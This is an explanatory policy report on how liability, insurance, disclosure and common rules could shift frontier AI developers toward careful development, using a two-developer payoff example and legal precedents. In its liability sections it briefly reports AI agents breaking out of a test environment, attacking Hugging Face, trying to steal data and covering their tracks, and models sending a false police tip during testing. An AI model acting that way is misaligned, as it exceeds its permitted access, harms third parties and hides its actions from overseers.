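# How regulators can change which AI development strategies win by changing the rules of competition

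## How the rules of competition decide whether careful AI developers win

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) compete for customers, investment and skilled staff, and to reach new capabilities first. Precautions take time, money and computing power that a company could otherwise use to compete, so a developer that spends heavily on them can fall behind one that does not. How far it falls behind depends partly on government rules about who pays when a system causes harm, what companies must publish, which suppliers public bodies may buy from, and what no company may do at all. By changing those rules, regulators can change which way of developing AI is most profitable, without first persuading any company to care more about safety.

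Karpf (2026) observes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that regulation rewards some uses of a technology and punishes others. Karpf considers the current race among a handful of companies for market share and investors' cash, with few restraints, likely to produce the worst outcomes. But competition need not always work against safety. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists incentives, liability, coordination and the commercial benefits of reliable systems among the factors that can change the result.

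### Who competes, and what care costs

The most important competitors are frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models of their time. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) lists the four biggest as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the AI arm of SpaceX. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, estimates that a few months usually separate American developers at most, and that their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to twelve months (ABC News, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, 2026).

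A great deal of money depends on which AI developers win. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs forecast of more than $7 trillion in spending on AI over five years. Frontier developers will have to earn a profit on that investment, which according to Mills means outpacing competitors. They also have to keep customers from switching to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run and which can be cheaper. Anthropic alone raised $81 billion in its initial public offering on November 19, 2026, the largest on record.

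Safety-heavy practices are precautions that slow a developer down or use up its resources, such as long testing before release, outside evaluation, devoting computing power to safety research, and delay when tests go badly. Anthropic's recent announcements give some idea of how much. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company has paused model launches and taken in embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with continuing, employee-like access. Anthropic also plans to wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it in research on more capable successors. It has also delayed the pretraining of its next model, the long first stage of training, by at least six weeks. If "a few months" means three, six weeks is about half of a typical lead over an American rival. The delay applies to pretraining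 and not to the rest of the company's research, but Anthropic is also moving technical employees into safeguards work, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January* (2026). Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, would go much further. He told Mills that the top companies should stop using their vast computing power to improve models, which would force a slowdown.

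Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or substantial parts of its commercial lead for its mission. This is the company's own account, and outsiders cannot easily check it. When StanislavKrym (2026) posted the passage about the pretraining pause on the forum LessWrong, in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, one reader asked whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent those weeks on later training stages anyway. The replies cited Anthropic's interest in keeping its reputation and the likelihood of a whistleblower, but nobody could point to a record of what the company's computers were doing. A regulator who wanted to reward delay would also have trouble verifying it.

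### The evidence that care is a disadvantage

Firms that invest heavily in reducing risk "may face competitive disadvantages" against firms that put speed first, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a research review that more than 100 experts helped guide (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). A developer that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors. Several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but Bengio and colleagues find only limited evidence on how well those measures work in the long term. They describe a similar trade-off for countries, which may hold back on safety if they think other countries are doing so.

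The word "may" is justified. Bengio and colleagues cite six works from 2019 to 2024 for the two claims about firms: mathematical models of an idealised race, a research agenda for such models, a literature review with an analysis of incentives, and policy essays. These works give reasons to expect a disadvantage, but none measures the customers or revenue that an AI company lost by being careful.

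Other recent work mostly restates the mechanism. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a company that cuts its safety testing to launch sooner. This improves its own expected market position and worsens that of its competitors, who then feel pressure to match the cut. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) acknowledges that companies have some profit motive to make AI safe if customers demand it or the companies fear costly regulation, but warns that fierce competition may distort the costs and benefits. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a structured survey of 272 specialists, experts disagreed in their comments. One expected firms to release models even when they knew internally that outsized harm was probable, while another expected developers to avoid an AI version of the Three Mile Island nuclear accident for fear of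 public and regulatory backlash.

There is a little evidence about how people behave in a development race. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) had participants choose between safe and unsafe development in two-player races with fixed competitive rules, and varied the private cost of taking risks. As the title reports, falling behind drove the unsafe choices. Because the players were individuals in a stylised game, the result is better evidence about the psychology of racing than about the finances of a large company.

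Anthropic's shares jumped on the news that it was delaying its next AI model, as Nolan (2026) noted in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, and they closed 15.9% higher that day. The rise may also have had other causes. According to 정 (2026), in *AI 개발속도 늦춰도 앤트로픽 16% 급등⋯뉴욕증시 동반 상승*, a Korean market report, bargain hunters seem to have been buying after the price fell below its initial level the week before. AI stocks were rising generally, Alphabet by 7.4%, and on the same day Reuters reported that Anthropic had found a weakness in encryption designed to resist quantum computers. One day's trading cannot separate these causes, but it is evidence against any simple claim that investors punish a company for delaying a model out of caution.

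So the direction of the effect is plausible, but its size is unknown. That size determines how strong a rule has to be.

### Two developers and a prize worth 100

The numbers in this example are invented. Two equally able developers compete for a prize worth 100, and each chooses once whether to be careful or fast. If they make the same choice, each wins half the time. If one is fast and the other careful, the fast one wins 80% of the time. Speed also causes accidents, and an accident at one company hurts both, for instance by frightening customers away from the whole industry. Each fast choice lowers each developer's expected payoff by 10. The table gives one developer's expected payoff for each pair of choices.

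| | Rival is careful | Rival is fast |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer is careful** | 50 | 10 |
| **Developer is fast** | 70 | 30 |

If both developers are careful, each expects 50, half the prize of 100. If both are fast, each still expects 50 from the prize but loses 10 for each of the two fast choices, which leaves 30. If only one is fast, the fast developer expects 80 minus 10, or 70, and the careful one expects 20 minus 10, or 10.

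A developer that goes fast gets 70 instead of 50 against a careful rival, and 30 instead of 10 against a fast one. Going fast is better by 20 whatever the rival does, so both go fast and end with 30, although each would get 50 if both were careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Neither developer has to be reckless to end up there, and replacing one chief executive with a more conscientious one would not help much, because that company would drop from 30 to 10 by being careful.

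The figure of 20 is a gain from speed of 30 minus the developer's own expected accident loss of 10. The gain from speed is the extra expected winnings a developer gets by being less careful than its rival. It is 30 because the chance of winning rises from 50% to 80%. (Against a fast rival, speed also adds 30, by raising the chance from 20% to 50%.) The developer does not count the further loss of 10 that its choice imposes on the rival.

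Now let a rule take an amount P from any developer that goes fast and give an amount R to any developer that is careful. Care beats speed against a careful rival if 50 + R is greater than 70 − P, and against a fast rival if 10 + R is greater than 30 − P. Both conditions reduce to the same one:

P + R > 20

Developers will choose care over speed only if the penalty on speed plus the reward for care exceeds 20. A penalty of 25 is enough on its own, as is a penalty of 12 combined with a reward of 9. A penalty of 15 alone does not improve safety, because both developers still go fast, and it reduces each one's payoff from 30 to 15.

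More generally, if the prize is V, the chance that a fast developer beats a careful one is p, and a developer's own expected loss from going fast is c, the condition is P + R > (p − ½)V − c. Doubling the prize to 200, with the other numbers unchanged, raises the threshold from 20 to 50. Researchers use formal models of the AI race to examine whether any penalty or reward can be large enough when the prize is the value of arriving first.

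In the example so far, accidents hurt only the two developers, but many real harms from AI fall on third parties. Bengio and colleagues cite non-consensual intimate images, whose victims suffer psychological and social harm that the maker of the AI system does not. Economists call this a market failure because the cost of developing the product doesn't include all the harm it does to society. Companies have less reason to prevent such harm when it is spread across many people, delayed or hard to trace.

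Suppose each fast choice also causes 40 in expected harm to outsiders. The developers do not bear this harm, so their payoffs in the table stay the same. When both go fast, outsiders lose 80, while the two developers together lose only 40 compared with the careful outcome. An agreement between the developers would not reliably fix this. If the companies lost nothing from accidents, each would get 50 whether both were careful or both went fast, so they would have no reason to prefer care, even though outsiders would still lose 80 when both went fast.

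### Where each kind of rule enters

Liability, a legal duty to pay for harm to others, raises the penalty P by charging developers for harm they would otherwise leave out of their decisions. If a fast developer causes 40 in expected harm to outsiders, it must pay for more than half of that harm on average before P exceeds 20. Liability can therefore work even if courts miss some cases, but if victims recover only a quarter of the harm, P is 10 and both developers still go fast. Bengio and colleagues consider it uncertain whether existing liability law suits general-purpose AI, because victims may be unable to trace a harm to a particular design choice and because model developers, application builders, deployers and users share responsibility.

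Government purchasing raises R by giving careful developers business that fast ones cannot get. For care to be the better choice whatever the rival does, each contract must be worth more than 20 if every careful developer receives its own, or more than 40 if two careful developers would have to split a single contract. If a single contract is worth only 30, a developer does better by being careful when its rival is fast (40 versus 30), but better by being fast when its rival is careful (70 versus 65). The likely result is one careful developer relying partly on government work and one fast developer winning most of the open market.

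A disclosure mandate, which requires companies to publish or report specified information, can lower p, the chance that a developer that cuts testing wins. Customers, investors and job applicants who can see which developer cut its testing may take their money or labour elsewhere. In the example, p has to fall from 80% to below 60% for care to become the better choice without any penalty or reward. The gain from speed is then less than 10, and the developer's own accident loss outweighs it. But disclosure works only if people act on it. If buyers look only at capability, p stays at 80%. Amodei believes that recruits already respond to responsible practices strongly enough to start a "race to the top", in which rivals copy a careful company.

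A common rule is a limit or standard that binds every competitor at once. It removes the option of moving fast, so all developers are careful and each gets 50. The regulator can set the rule without estimating the gain from speed. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) makes this case for coordinated pacing, which means slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. It argues that developers would gain time for safety without sacrificing commercial advantage.

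Berkowitz reports that David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, responded by daring OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down voluntarily or else show that their call was a bid for regulatory capture, meaning rules that serve the regulated companies. The example suggests that this is a poor test of sincerity. A developer that truly prefers 50 to 30 will support a rule that applies to both developers but refuse to be careful alone, because that brings it 10. Refusing doesn't establish good faith either, since a company seeking protection from smaller competitors could do the same.

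### Profitable care and compulsory care

A penalty, reward or shift in the odds that meets the condition makes care more profitable than speed. A common rule may only make care compulsory, in which case either developer could still gain 20 by choosing speed, through an exemption its rival lacks or a breach that nobody detects. Repealing the rule for both developers would benefit neither, since each one's payoff would fall from 50 to 30.

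Enforcement must meet a version of the same condition. If inspectors catch one breach in four and a caught developer keeps its winnings, the fine has to exceed 80 before obeying the rule is the better choice. A regulator can avoid this condition only by physically or legally preventing the fast choice before it happens. Amodei's proposal would do this by blocking the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety, but it depends on inspectors knowing what a developer is training.

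The two approaches also differ in what they lead a developer to do beyond the minimum. A company under a fixed standard gains nothing from exceeding it, and every extra week of testing costs it money. If more care brings in more income, the company has a reason to look for better and cheaper precautions, but it has just as much reason to only appear careful if that earns the same money. Compulsion has the advantage when regulators do not know how large the gain from speed is, and they currently do not know. A penalty set slightly too low leaves both developers going fast, while a ban that inspectors can enforce works however large the gain is. Amodei's outline for American legislation, as Lotz lists it, has five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI systems that improve themselves, and pacing. Most of these would make care compulsory without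 changing the gain from speed.

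## The case for making AI developers pay for the harm they cause

Regulators usually know less than a developer about which precautions would make its new model safer, and a rule that prescribes particular tests can be out of date within a year. Supporters of liability think a government doesn't need this knowledge if the company that has it also pays for the damage. A developer that expects to pay when its system shuts down a hospital has a reason to look for weaknesses that no inspector has thought of, fix them as cheaply as possible, and keep looking as its models change.

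People who disagree about most other AI policy hold some version of this view. *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, whose administration prefers lawsuits to new safety rules, told Congress in September 2026 that the best way to guarantee safety is that "creators are liable for what they build and generate". Senator Josh Hawley, who does want new rules, told a hearing that AI agents are products, and that people who make one recklessly should answer for it if it crashes an emergency room or shuts down a bank (*Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents*, Roll Call, 2026). The policy writer Dean Ball drafted a federal statute, the *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025), to strengthen the common law, the rules that judges build up case by case, as a way of governing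 AI. It would also delay precautionary regulation for a three-year "learning period".

The economist Steven Shavell set out a general theory of when liability works better than regulation in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). Liability works better when companies know more than officials about the risks, and it is cheaper to run because courts act only after harm occurs. Regulation works better when companies could not pay for the harm they might do, or when victims are unlikely to sue successfully. All four considerations seem to apply to frontier AI, so the theory alone does not show which approach suits it better.

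### Negligence and strict liability

Most claims for accidental harm rest on negligence. The victim must show that the company owed them a duty of care, that it took less than reasonable care, and that this caused the harm. American courts often explain reasonable care with Judge Learned Hand's 1947 formula, under which a defendant is negligent if it skipped a precaution that cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent. Suppose an extra month of testing costs a developer $10 million and cuts the chance of a $1 billion accident from 5% to 3%. The testing would prevent $20 million in expected harm, so skipping it is negligent.

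Strict liability applies even if the defendant took reasonable care, though the victim still has to prove that the defendant's activity caused the harm. Courts have long applied strict liability to unusually dangerous activities such as blasting. It is narrower for products, because the victim also has to show that the product was defective, which is hard to show for a model whose behaviour nobody fully specified.

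In the two-developer example, going fast was worth 20 more to a developer than being careful, whatever its rival did. Suppose going fast also carries a 6% chance of causing 1,000 in harm to outsiders, an expected harm of 60. If courts make the developer pay for half of the harm, it expects to pay 30, which is more than the 20 it gains by going fast, so being careful becomes the better choice. The same is true for any share above one third, because a third of 60 is 20.

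The example so far assumes that a careful developer causes no harm. Suppose instead that care lowers the risk from 6% to 1%. Under strict liability with full payment, a fast developer expects to pay 60 and a careful one 10, so speed costs an extra 50. Under a negligence rule, the careful developer pays nothing, so speed costs an extra 60. A negligence rule therefore encourages care more strongly, as long as judges can recognise carelessness.

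Courts may not be able to tell which precautions an AI developer should have taken. There are few precedents on how careful an AI company has to be, as Eastland (2026) notes in *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, and a judge cannot fault a developer for omitting a precaution the judge has never heard of. Suppose a careful developer still has a 1% risk of causing a harm of 1,000, and a research project that costs 4 would cut that risk to 0.5%. Under strict liability, the project saves the developer 5 in expected damages, so the developer pays for it. Under negligence, it saves nothing unless a court would have expected it, because a careful developer is already not liable. The argument that liability leads developers to find precautions nobody can specify in advance therefore applies mainly to strict liability. It is weaker for the existing law on which the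 Trump administration relies, much of which requires proof of carelessness or of a defect.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, has written the stricter version into a model bill for American states. The *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026) treats frontier AI as an ultra-hazardous activity when it causes catastrophic harm. According to the institute's summary (2026), victims would not have to prove a defect, and a developer could not defend itself by arguing that its model "acted on its own". The bill would exempt start-ups, university researchers and companies that only deploy a model.

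### Charging for near misses

Strict liability does little to deter a company that cannot pay the damages. If a developer with only 200 in assets causes 1,000 in harm by racing, it loses the 200 and goes bankrupt. Its expected loss from racing is therefore 6% of 200, or 12, which is less than the 20 it gains, so it keeps racing. Raising the damages to 10,000 would not change its choice. Only a developer with more than about 333 to lose would choose care. Lawyers call a company judgment-proof when it cannot pay the full damages a court could award.

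Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, proposed a way around this in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Courts award punitive damages on top of compensation, normally to punish malice or recklessness. Weil would allow them even without malice or recklessness when an AI system does limited harm in a way that could easily have turned into a catastrophe. The damages would reflect the catastrophic risk that the developer had taken. The developer would then pay for that risk before a catastrophe could bankrupt it or destroy the courts that would collect the money.

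Suppose going fast brings a 0.5% chance of a catastrophe costing 5,000, and a 20% chance of a smaller accident that costs 25 but could have been much worse. Under ordinary compensation, the developer with 200 in assets expects to pay 5 for smaller accidents and 1 for the catastrophe, far less than the 20 it gains by going fast. But the expected harm from the catastrophe is 25. Charging for that harm through the smaller accidents, which happen 20% of the time, adds 125 to the bill for each one. Each smaller accident then costs the developer 150, which it can afford. Its expected bill for these accidents rises to 30, which is more than it gains by going fast, so it chooses to be careful.

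The method depends on smaller accidents being much more common than disasters. If the chance of a smaller accident were 2%, the added award would be 1,250 and the developer would be judgment-proof again. The United States Supreme Court also held in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that punitive awards of more than about nine times the compensation will seldom be constitutional. The ratio in this example is five to one, but a minor incident that came close to causing a pandemic could call for a ratio in the thousands.

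There have been many possible near misses. In one, roughly 1,000 AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, as LaCasse recounts in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*. The agents were OpenAI's, and according to 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, they broke out of a test environment and tried to steal data and cover their tracks. A court applying Weil's rule would have to decide how likely such an episode was to end in something far worse. No accident statistics exist for that, so the award would depend on testimony from experts who disagree widely. Even a crude estimate would be better than today's implicit figure of zero, but developers would find it hard to plan around awards that might vary tenfold from one jury to the next.

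### Insurance as a regulator

Weil also favours making developers carry liability insurance, which could deal with judgment-proof companies more directly. If the law required both developers in the example to insure against the full 1,000, an insurer that could tell fast developers from careful ones would charge the fast ones about 60 and the careful ones almost nothing. For the company with only 200 in assets, going fast would then cost 60 instead of 12, and it would have to pay this every year, before anything had gone wrong.

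But an insurer that cannot tell fast companies from careful ones has to charge both the same premium. A company then pays nothing extra for going fast, so it has even less reason to be careful than the poor company had without insurance, when it stood to lose 12. Economists call it moral hazard when people take less care because somebody else bears the loss.

Legal scholars have long argued about which effect wins, and *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) collects cases on both sides. Insurers have enforced private safety codes, audited their customers, paid for safety research and even lobbied for stricter regulation. They have also underpriced risks to win market share, accepted box-ticking in place of precautions, and encouraged customers to hide information. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks, though the company did not fund the research. The paper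 finds little to gain from insuring small, frequent accidents, because customers already punish unreliable products. It finds the gain in insuring rare catastrophes that hit people who are not customers, where neither the market nor the ordinary psychology of a young industry pushes companies to take care.

The insurance that developers already hold covers little of the harm from those catastrophes. According to Trout, the policies probably cover false statements by chatbots and copyright claims, but almost certainly exclude war-like acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and the failure of critical infrastructure. They also cap what the insurer pays on any one claim. Trout proposes that the law require developers to carry insurance for catastrophes only, from either a single specialised insurer or a mutual that the few major developers own together. A single insurer would have no competitor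 to undercut it by asking developers fewer questions. A mutual would also give each developer a direct financial interest in how careful the others were, since all would share the loss. The proposal would forbid "pure captives", insurers owned by the one company they insure, because a developer that insures itself transfers no risk to anybody who would monitor it.

Trout thinks a broad mandate to insure against every kind of AI accident would work less well, because a developer could satisfy it with a cheap policy that provides little coverage, without changing how it trains models.

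### What happened when other industries had to pay

The American payment-card industry ran something close to an experiment in shifting liability. Until October 2015, the bank that issued a card usually bore the loss when a criminal used a counterfeit copy in a shop. That month, Visa, Mastercard and the other networks moved the loss to whichever side, bank or shop, had not adopted chip technology. Shops did not have to buy chip readers, but Visa's count of merchant locations that accepted chip cards rose from 392,000 in September 2015 to 3.1 million in December 2018. By then, the value of counterfeit fraud at merchants who had upgraded was 76% lower than before the change.

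Some of the fraud moved to remote payments. In *Changes in U.S. Payments Fraud from 2012 to 2016* (2018), the Federal Reserve found that fraud with cards used in person fell from $3.68 billion in 2015 to $2.91 billion in 2016. Fraud with cards used remotely, mostly online, rose from $3.40 billion to $4.57 billion, so the total went up. Online shopping was growing anyway, so not all of the increase came from criminals changing their methods. Still, a rule that moves the cost of one kind of harm can leave companies and criminals free to concentrate on another. The shops also knew which precaution to buy, since European banks had used chips for years. The card shift is therefore good evidence that liability can spread a known precaution quickly, but not that it leads anyone to discover a new one, which is what its supporters expect from AI companies.

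Results from Britain are less clear. Since 7 October 2024 the Payment Systems Regulator has required banks and payment firms to reimburse people tricked into sending money to fraudsters, up to £85,000 a claim. The firm that sends the payment and the firm that receives it each pay half. The receiving firm holds the fraudster's account, and before the rule it had little financial reason to close it. UK Finance, the industry's trade body, reported losses of £450.7 million from this kind of fraud in 2024, 2% less than the year before, while the number of cases fell by 20%. In the first half of 2025 cases fell by a further 8% compared with a year earlier, but losses rose by 12% to £257.5 million. The rule has made reimbursement more certain, but it is unclear whether it has reduced fraud, because it was in force for only the last three months of 2024, many banks were already reimbursing victims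 under a voluntary code, and there is no group of British banks outside the rule to compare with.

Workers' compensation, which American states introduced in the early twentieth century, makes employers pay for injuries at work regardless of fault, usually through insurance. Larger employers' premiums rise with their own record of claims. In studies published in 1989 and 1990, the economists Michael Moore and Kip Viscusi combined survey data on workers with federal counts of workplace deaths, and compared workers in states that paid different levels of benefit. They estimated that deaths on the job would be between a fifth and a third higher without the system. States with generous benefits may differ in other ways that also save lives, so the estimate is less secure than one from an experiment. But deaths are a useful measure because higher benefits can tempt workers to report more minor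 injuries, but not more deaths. Of the precedents here, this is the most encouraging for liability. It also combines no-fault payment with premiums that depend on conduct, which is roughly what Weil and Trout want for AI.

Evidence from aviation, however, suggests that manufacturer liability can make accidents more likely. In 1994 Congress barred most lawsuits against the makers of small aircraft once an aircraft was 18 years old. In *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (2012), Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok compared aircraft just under and just over that age, and found that accidents became less likely when the manufacturer's liability ended. Pilots and owners also behaved more cautiously, which fits the explanation that people take more care when they cannot expect to recover money from the maker.

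This is a serious finding, but it concerns aircraft built and sold long before, whose design the threat of a lawsuit could no longer change. The study therefore mainly measures how liability affects a product's users. The pilot of a small plane controls much of the risk and is often among the victims, whereas a hospital that loses its records to a stranger's AI agent controls very little. Pilots are more like the businesses that deploy agents, because those businesses decide what an agent may see and do. If developers had to pay for all the harm, those businesses might give agents their passwords too freely, so a liability rule for AI probably has to leave some of the cost with them.

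### What the law requires in December 2026

The broadest rule is the European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which takes effect on 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Manufacturers must compensate individuals, but not businesses, for death, injury, property damage or data loss caused by a defective product, even if they were not careless. A court can order the company to hand over evidence, and it can presume that the product was defective or that the defect caused the harm when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The directive covers products that go on sale or into service after that date, so most AI systems already in use stay under the 1985 rules.

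Under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, a manufacturer can escape liability by proving that the scientific and technical knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect, unless the member state has chosen to remove this defence. The defence gives developers less reason than full strict liability would to look for dangers that nobody yet understands. Supporters of liability would most want to preserve that incentive. In 2025 the European Commission withdrew a companion proposal that would have made negligence claims over AI easier.

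The United States has no federal statute on AI liability, and the Trump administration thinks it doesn't need one. Bessent and David Sacks argue that existing liability law would work better than new rules, and Eastland reports that Trump wants the Justice Department to step in if models get out of control. After Anthropic revealed that its models had sent a false tip to the police during testing, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force told companies on 9 October 2026 to disclose incidents immediately and remedy any harm. Its statement did not specify the consequences of disobeying.

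It is doubtful whether existing law covers the cases that prompted this. The main federal hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, requires prosecutors to prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised, and no human at OpenAI told its agents to break into anything. Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, quotes Leonard Bailey, who used to run a cybersecurity unit at the Justice Department and would not bring such a charge under the present law. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer in the field, disagrees, arguing that after the third or fourth incident a company can hardly claim it did not know what its agents could do. Weil told Bloomberg that agents could do things that would be crimes if a human did them, and that perhaps nobody would be liable. The penalty for developing AI quickly could therefore be close to zero for such harms in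 December 2026, despite the administration's enthusiasm for lawsuits.

Civil claims have better prospects. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the Senate hearing that state law on accidental harm and the Federal Trade Commission's ban on unfair and deceptive practices could both apply. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* describes *Garcia v. Character.AI*, a case over a chatbot that allegedly contributed to a minor's suicide. The court let a product liability claim go ahead, reasoning that the app could count as a product. Character.AI and Google agreed to settle in January 2026, and no appeals court reviewed the ruling.

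Members of Congress have proposed several ways to fill the gaps. None of the bills described here had become law when the Senate and the press debated the subject in October.

Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026, in a release that Targeted News Service carried. It would amend the hacking statute to make developers civilly and criminally liable if they fail to put reasonable safeguards on an agent that they knew, or should have known, could hack, which is essentially a negligence standard. 葉 adds that businesses operating an agent would also be liable for harm they knew it might recklessly cause, and that Murphy spoke of prison for executives. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, says the senators have introduced the bill, but LaCasse, writing a day later, reports only that they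 plan to.

Representative Lori Trahan's draft Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct Act, or CLAIM Act, goes further on the central point. It would hold developers responsible for harm even if they took reasonable care, according to Stanciuc. It is meant to make it easier for third parties to sue, as Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. Third parties are the victims developers have the least commercial reason to protect. Trahan released the act on 7 October 2026 as a discussion draft, an early text on which members invite comment before introducing a bill.

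Two older proposals rely on product law. Senators Josh Hawley and Dick Durbin introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025 to class AI systems as products (Hawley's office, *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, 2025). Companies that deploy AI could be liable for misusing or altering a system, but could ask a court to drop them from the case if the developer is available and solvent (National Law Review, *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems*, 2025). They would then have a reason to avoid developers that could not pay damages. Senator Marsha Blackburn's discussion draft of March 2026 would allow negligence, strict liability and warranty claims while overriding state AI rules. It had not reached a committee when the law firm Barnes & Thornburg described it in *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes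 to AI Liability*.

Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced in June 2025, would give AI developers a safe harbour, or conditional protection from liability, when doctors, lawyers and other licensed professionals use their systems. The developer would have to publish technical documentation about the model, and the professional would be responsible for the advice. NBC News reported that the protection would not extend to reckless or wilful misconduct. A safe harbour rewards careful developers only if its conditions are hard to meet in a hurry. If a fast developer can produce the same documents as a careful one, both gain the protection and both face a smaller penalty for rushing.

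On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models, as Claims Journal reported in *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). They rely on California's law against unfair business practices and cite the companies' own warnings about the danger to humanity. The case is only weeks old, but if the nonprofits won, the court order would work like a ban rather than a price on harm.

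### Causation, catastrophe and companies that cannot pay

Victims often cannot show that an AI system harmed them, or even find out that one was involved. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration makes this point about discrimination by automated systems in *Liability Rules and Standards*. The problem is worse when many AI agents from several companies interact. Trout thinks that unless the law changes, developers are unlikely to face liability for much of the harm from such interactions. Strict liability does not help here, because victims must still prove cause even though they no longer have to prove fault. The European presumptions help more, but in the two-developer example they would have to raise the share of harm that victims are compensated for above a third.

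Liability is more complicated when someone misuses a model, because a criminal stands between the developer and the victim. LawAI, a legal research group, has told senators that existing law will do too little to deter malicious use of AI. The Fulcrum describes a "light-touch" federal framework that would spare developers responsibility when a third party misuses their tools. Developers would then face no penalty for one of the main routes to large-scale harm, even when better safeguards on the model could have stopped an attack.

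Liability can also make incidents harder to discover. The agent incidents of 2026 came to light largely because the companies disclosed them, and the more a company stands to pay after an incident, the more reason it has not to look for one, record what it finds or tell the victim. Ordinary lawsuits already create this incentive, but while a hacked shop usually knows it was hacked, the logs that connect the attack to a particular model may exist only on the developer's servers. Liability for AI would therefore need a separate duty to report, with penalties for concealment higher than the damages a company could hope to avoid.

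A catastrophe could cost more than any insurer can cover. Trout estimates that commercial insurers could cover at most about $20 billion for one company. The Future of Life Institute's model bill is based partly on the finding that victims and deployers could not absorb or insure against the worst harms either. Trout has suggested elsewhere that the government could act as insurer of last resort and charge developers premiums based on their risk, which would in effect be a tax on danger. This could work for harms too large for any company to repay, including those that would leave nobody to sue. But officials would have to estimate the risk themselves, and the appeal of liability was that they would not need to.

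Trout was surprised to conclude that a bill of $20 billion would be very unlikely to bankrupt Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta or Amazon, which each have net assets of hundreds of billions of dollars. It could bankrupt many start-ups, and Trout was unsure about OpenAI and Anthropic. Those figures date from mid-2025, when Anthropic's annualised revenue was about $2 billion. After its public offering, Anthropic could probably pay such a bill too. The company with only 200 in assets is therefore a poor model of how a $20 billion accident would affect the leading developers, though it remains a good model of small ones.

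But AI could cause far more harm than the $20 billion that insurers could cover at most. The economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers put the cost of Covid-19 to the United States at about $16 trillion, 800 times as much, and no AI company could pay for harm on that scale. Trout's finding therefore removes the objection for large accidents but not for the largest ones. For those, Weil's near-miss damages and a government premium are the only forms of liability with much chance of working.

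Trout also doubts that developers take too little care because they couldn't pay for the harm. He asks whether Sam Altman or Elon Musk would act very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash against a major accident, and guesses that they would not. This is only an intuition, but if it is right, it counts against liability in general, because even companies that could pay would not be deterred. A large enough prize could have this effect. With a prize of 300 instead of 100, going fast is worth 80 more than being careful, so a developer that had to pay for all of the expected harm of 60 would still race.

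## The case for making each developer's safety record public

Liability applies only after harm occurs, and a developer may race for a large enough prize even if it expects to pay full damages. Publishing safety records could work earlier. It may change who wins, even without penalizing speed, because customers who can see that a developer cut its testing can buy from a more careful one. Officials could require publication without knowing which precautions work or what a catastrophe would cost. The hard part is making companies publish their records in a form that other people can use.

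### How a bad record could cost a developer business

Suppose a hospital group is choosing between two AI systems, one tested by its developer for three months and the other for three weeks. The difference will affect the sale only if the group hears about it, understands why it matters, and cares enough to give up whatever the less-tested system does better. The same conditions apply to an engineer with two job offers, an investor or an insurer.

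A large share of buyers may have to respond to the safety records before they change which strategy wins. In the two-developer example, being careful becomes the better choice once a fast developer's chance of beating a careful one falls from 80% to below 60%. Suppose a quarter of the prize comes from buyers who always choose the more careful developer if they can tell which it is, and the other buyers choose as before. The fast developer then expects 80% of the remaining three quarters, or 60%, which is the break-even point, so more than a quarter of the market has to respond. If only half of the buyers who care about safety can read the records correctly, more than half of the market has to care. If 5% of the market responds, the fast developer still wins 76% of the time, and its payoff is still 16 higher than if it had been careful.

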